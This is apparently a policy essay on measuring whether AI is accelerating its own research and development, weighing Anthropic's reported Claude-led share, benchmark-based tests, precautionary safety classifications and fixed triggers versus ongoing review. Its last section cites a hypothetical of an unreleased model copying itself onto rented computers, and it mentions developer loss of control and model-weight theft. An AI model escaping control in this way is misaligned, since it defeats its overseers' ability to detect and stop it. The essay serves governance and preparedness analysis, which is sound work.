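In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development and that the company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that the company published the first figure alongside three measurements meant to help convey the pace of development, so readers might well expect the two to move together. A monitor's log at the end of that month might have looked like this:

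| Anomaly | Harmless explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Work led by Claude rises from under 1% to 26% in six months | People must still review the code, and review is now the bottleneck | The next system cards show little change in pace, even if Claude's share keeps rising |
| The same rise | The AI systems that rated the work overrate AI's contribution | People who rate a sample of the same tasks find a lower share |
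| Users of the best internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive | They guessed with little effort | Timed tasks show a much smaller gain |

Anthropic says that human review now limits its output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which is evidence for the first explanation. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Claude's 26 percent could not by itself double the speed of the work, because Claude would have to do half the work instantly.

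But other work had changed as well. Mint reports that AI led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it collaborated on about 64 percent beyond the 26 percent that Claude led. Suppose Claude did its 26 percent instantly, collaboration made the 64 percent go 1.6 times as fast, and the last 10 percent took as long as before. All the work would then take half the time (0.64 ÷ 1.6 + 0.10 = 0.50). This 1.6-fold gain from collaboration is much smaller than the twelvefold gain that staff reported. The calculation assumes that the percentages measure time and that tasks are done one after another. It also measures the speed of work, and Anthropic warns in its safety policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

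If staff used Claude more, it would lead a larger share of the work and they would feel faster, so the monitor should not count these two anomalies as independent signs of a faster pace. The anomalies also fit a single harmless explanation, that staff use Claude for nearly everything and feel much faster, while finished code waits for review. The Israelis had no such single explanation in 1973, so the log does not justify great alarm.

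The monitor then has to ask whether the reassuring finding could have detected a recent doubling. A public test that Anterola and colleagues propose shows why this is difficult. It compares the composite benchmark score of a company's newest leading model with that of one at least three months older, then compares the rate of improvement with an earlier trend. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, about 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is 44 points a year, about 2.7 times the trend of 16. The threshold is five times the trend, so Mythos did not cross it.

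They chose a factor of five because OpenAI's policy refers to a generational improvement in one-fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Three months at five times the normal pace gives fifteen months of progress, twelve more than normal. Anthropic's policy refers to double the normal pace, which also gives twelve extra months over a year. By the same calculation, the interval before Mythos gave about seven extra months. A single interval can therefore exceed double the normal pace without showing that the pace is sustained.

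Anterola and colleagues point out that their test looks backwards, since a model cannot help to build itself. Companies also use new models privately before releasing them, so a September finding based on released models would probably have missed a doubling that began in July. "No sustained doubling" was therefore weak evidence about the summer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* conceded that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

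The log should also record both the disagreement of outsiders who had expected a smaller acceleration and that of the Redwood writer, who set a lower bar for a doubling. A fair assessment would have been that the pace had risen by at least half and that a doubling was possible, because the published evidence could not rule one out. The response was a separate question. Asking for data on unreleased models would have disrupted little, and METR was already examining Anthropic's internal data. Stopping training would have needed much stronger evidence.

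The prediction in the first row did not hold, since the next system card and METR's November assessment both reported a faster pace. METR's figure was higher partly because it counted unreleased models, so the review bottleneck may still have been real. Hindsight also weakens this exercise, as it did the CIA's Cuban replay, because anyone who fills in this log today already knows what METR found.

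### Safeguards adopted before the evidence was clear

Companies already separate assessment from response when they apply stricter safeguards because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several developers took this kind of precaution in 2025, announcing either that a new model had triggered an early-warning alert or that further testing might show it had crossed a threshold.

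| Date | Model | Capability in question | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Still inconclusive a year later |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Helping novices to create known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI still applied the level to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but found the help "modest" |
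| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Nothing decisive about this model |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Attacking well-defended systems with little or no human help | OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September |

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed the third level, but the company prepared it because future models might. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed it. Anthropic added filters that block a narrow class of answers about weapons, and limited how fast data can leave its secure systems, to make the model harder to steal. It wanted to practise with the protections before they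 became necessary, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 was below the threshold. The protections sometimes block legitimate questions, as Anthropic acknowledged.

The later laboratory trials did not settle the matter, because even the gain with Opus 4.5 fell just short of the twofold gain Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold, because the wording was too vague.

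OpenAI's record is similar. It said in its system card for ChatGPT agent that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as "High" capability. It did the same with GPT-5 the next month. Later indicators conflict. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, where experts score about 22 percent, scores rose from about 30 percent for GPT-4o to 52 percent for GPT-5.5. But the measured help in getting someone through every stage of making a weapon remained small.

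In cybersecurity, OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex again used "High" as a precaution. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, it had decided that Astra had reached that level. The later decision supported the August precaution, although OpenAI made both judgements itself.

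A reader of the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that has reached a safety level and one that a company merely treats as if it had. In the second case, the company should keep investigating and may remove the safeguards. If it never resolves the question, the two cases are the same in practice. Bomber crews shut down their engines when an alarm proved false. AI companies had good reason to keep their safeguards because later models were more capable, but they should still say what evidence would end a provisional classification.

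### Fixed triggers or continuing assessment?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating AI indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The RAND researchers add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute a threshold's significance when a model reaches it, and that they need context to choose a response. They would use indicators to structure continuing assessment and give people a shared vocabulary. For example, they would track how much of AI research is automated to help judge whether AI could speed up its own development.

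The report's historical argument is weaker than it looks. Governments had mostly not promised to act when an AI system passed an examination, so their inaction does not show that such promises fail. The report also recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are consistent with its argument if they start a review and leave the response open. But people could easily disagree about whether the second one has been met. Anthropic's figure is 26 percent if "substantially automated" means that Claude leads the work, and over 90 percent if collaboration is enough.

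The alternative is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific measure if a model reaches a specific capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such commitments need not slow AI development until they are triggered, apart from the work of designing and running the tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that these commitments settle who will act and how, without requiring a forecast of when. The 1973 case also suggests, though this is an inference, that people under pressure find reasons to wait, and that they would find it harder to explain away a sign after agreeing in public what it would mean.

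Commitments can still fail. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no universally accepted thresholds for severe risk, and recommends combining capability tests with studies of attackers and likely damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company's promise to halt development if it has not specified safeguards for its most dangerous models. The company need not show that the safeguards work, and the promise takes effect only after a model has become that dangerous. Commercial pressure is another problem. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

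The type of danger should decide between the two approaches. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the hazard and its consequences. Their examples are AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control. They compare this with the rule that countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. California's law is slower, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

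A fixed trigger that responds to the presence of a harm works badly when the harm never stops, because the trigger would always be on. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around half a million people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues would instead watch for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of such harm, as banks do with fraud losses. This is close to RAND's advice, but it requires a reliable baseline, and AI companies do not yet publish comparable figures.

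The two approaches can be combined. Crossing a threshold could require a company to hold a review by a fixed date and apply provisional safeguards in the meantime. The reviewers could lift the safeguards, but only with written reasons. This combination is an inference. The companies' precautionary classifications are similar but have no fixed review date.

Governments must also be able to respond. Mengesha and colleagues ask what would happen if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, including who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it. In their pilot study, joint international action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule they tried, which suggests that governments could prepare before they agree on how likely a crisis is. But they rated only 13 of 65 government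 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative.
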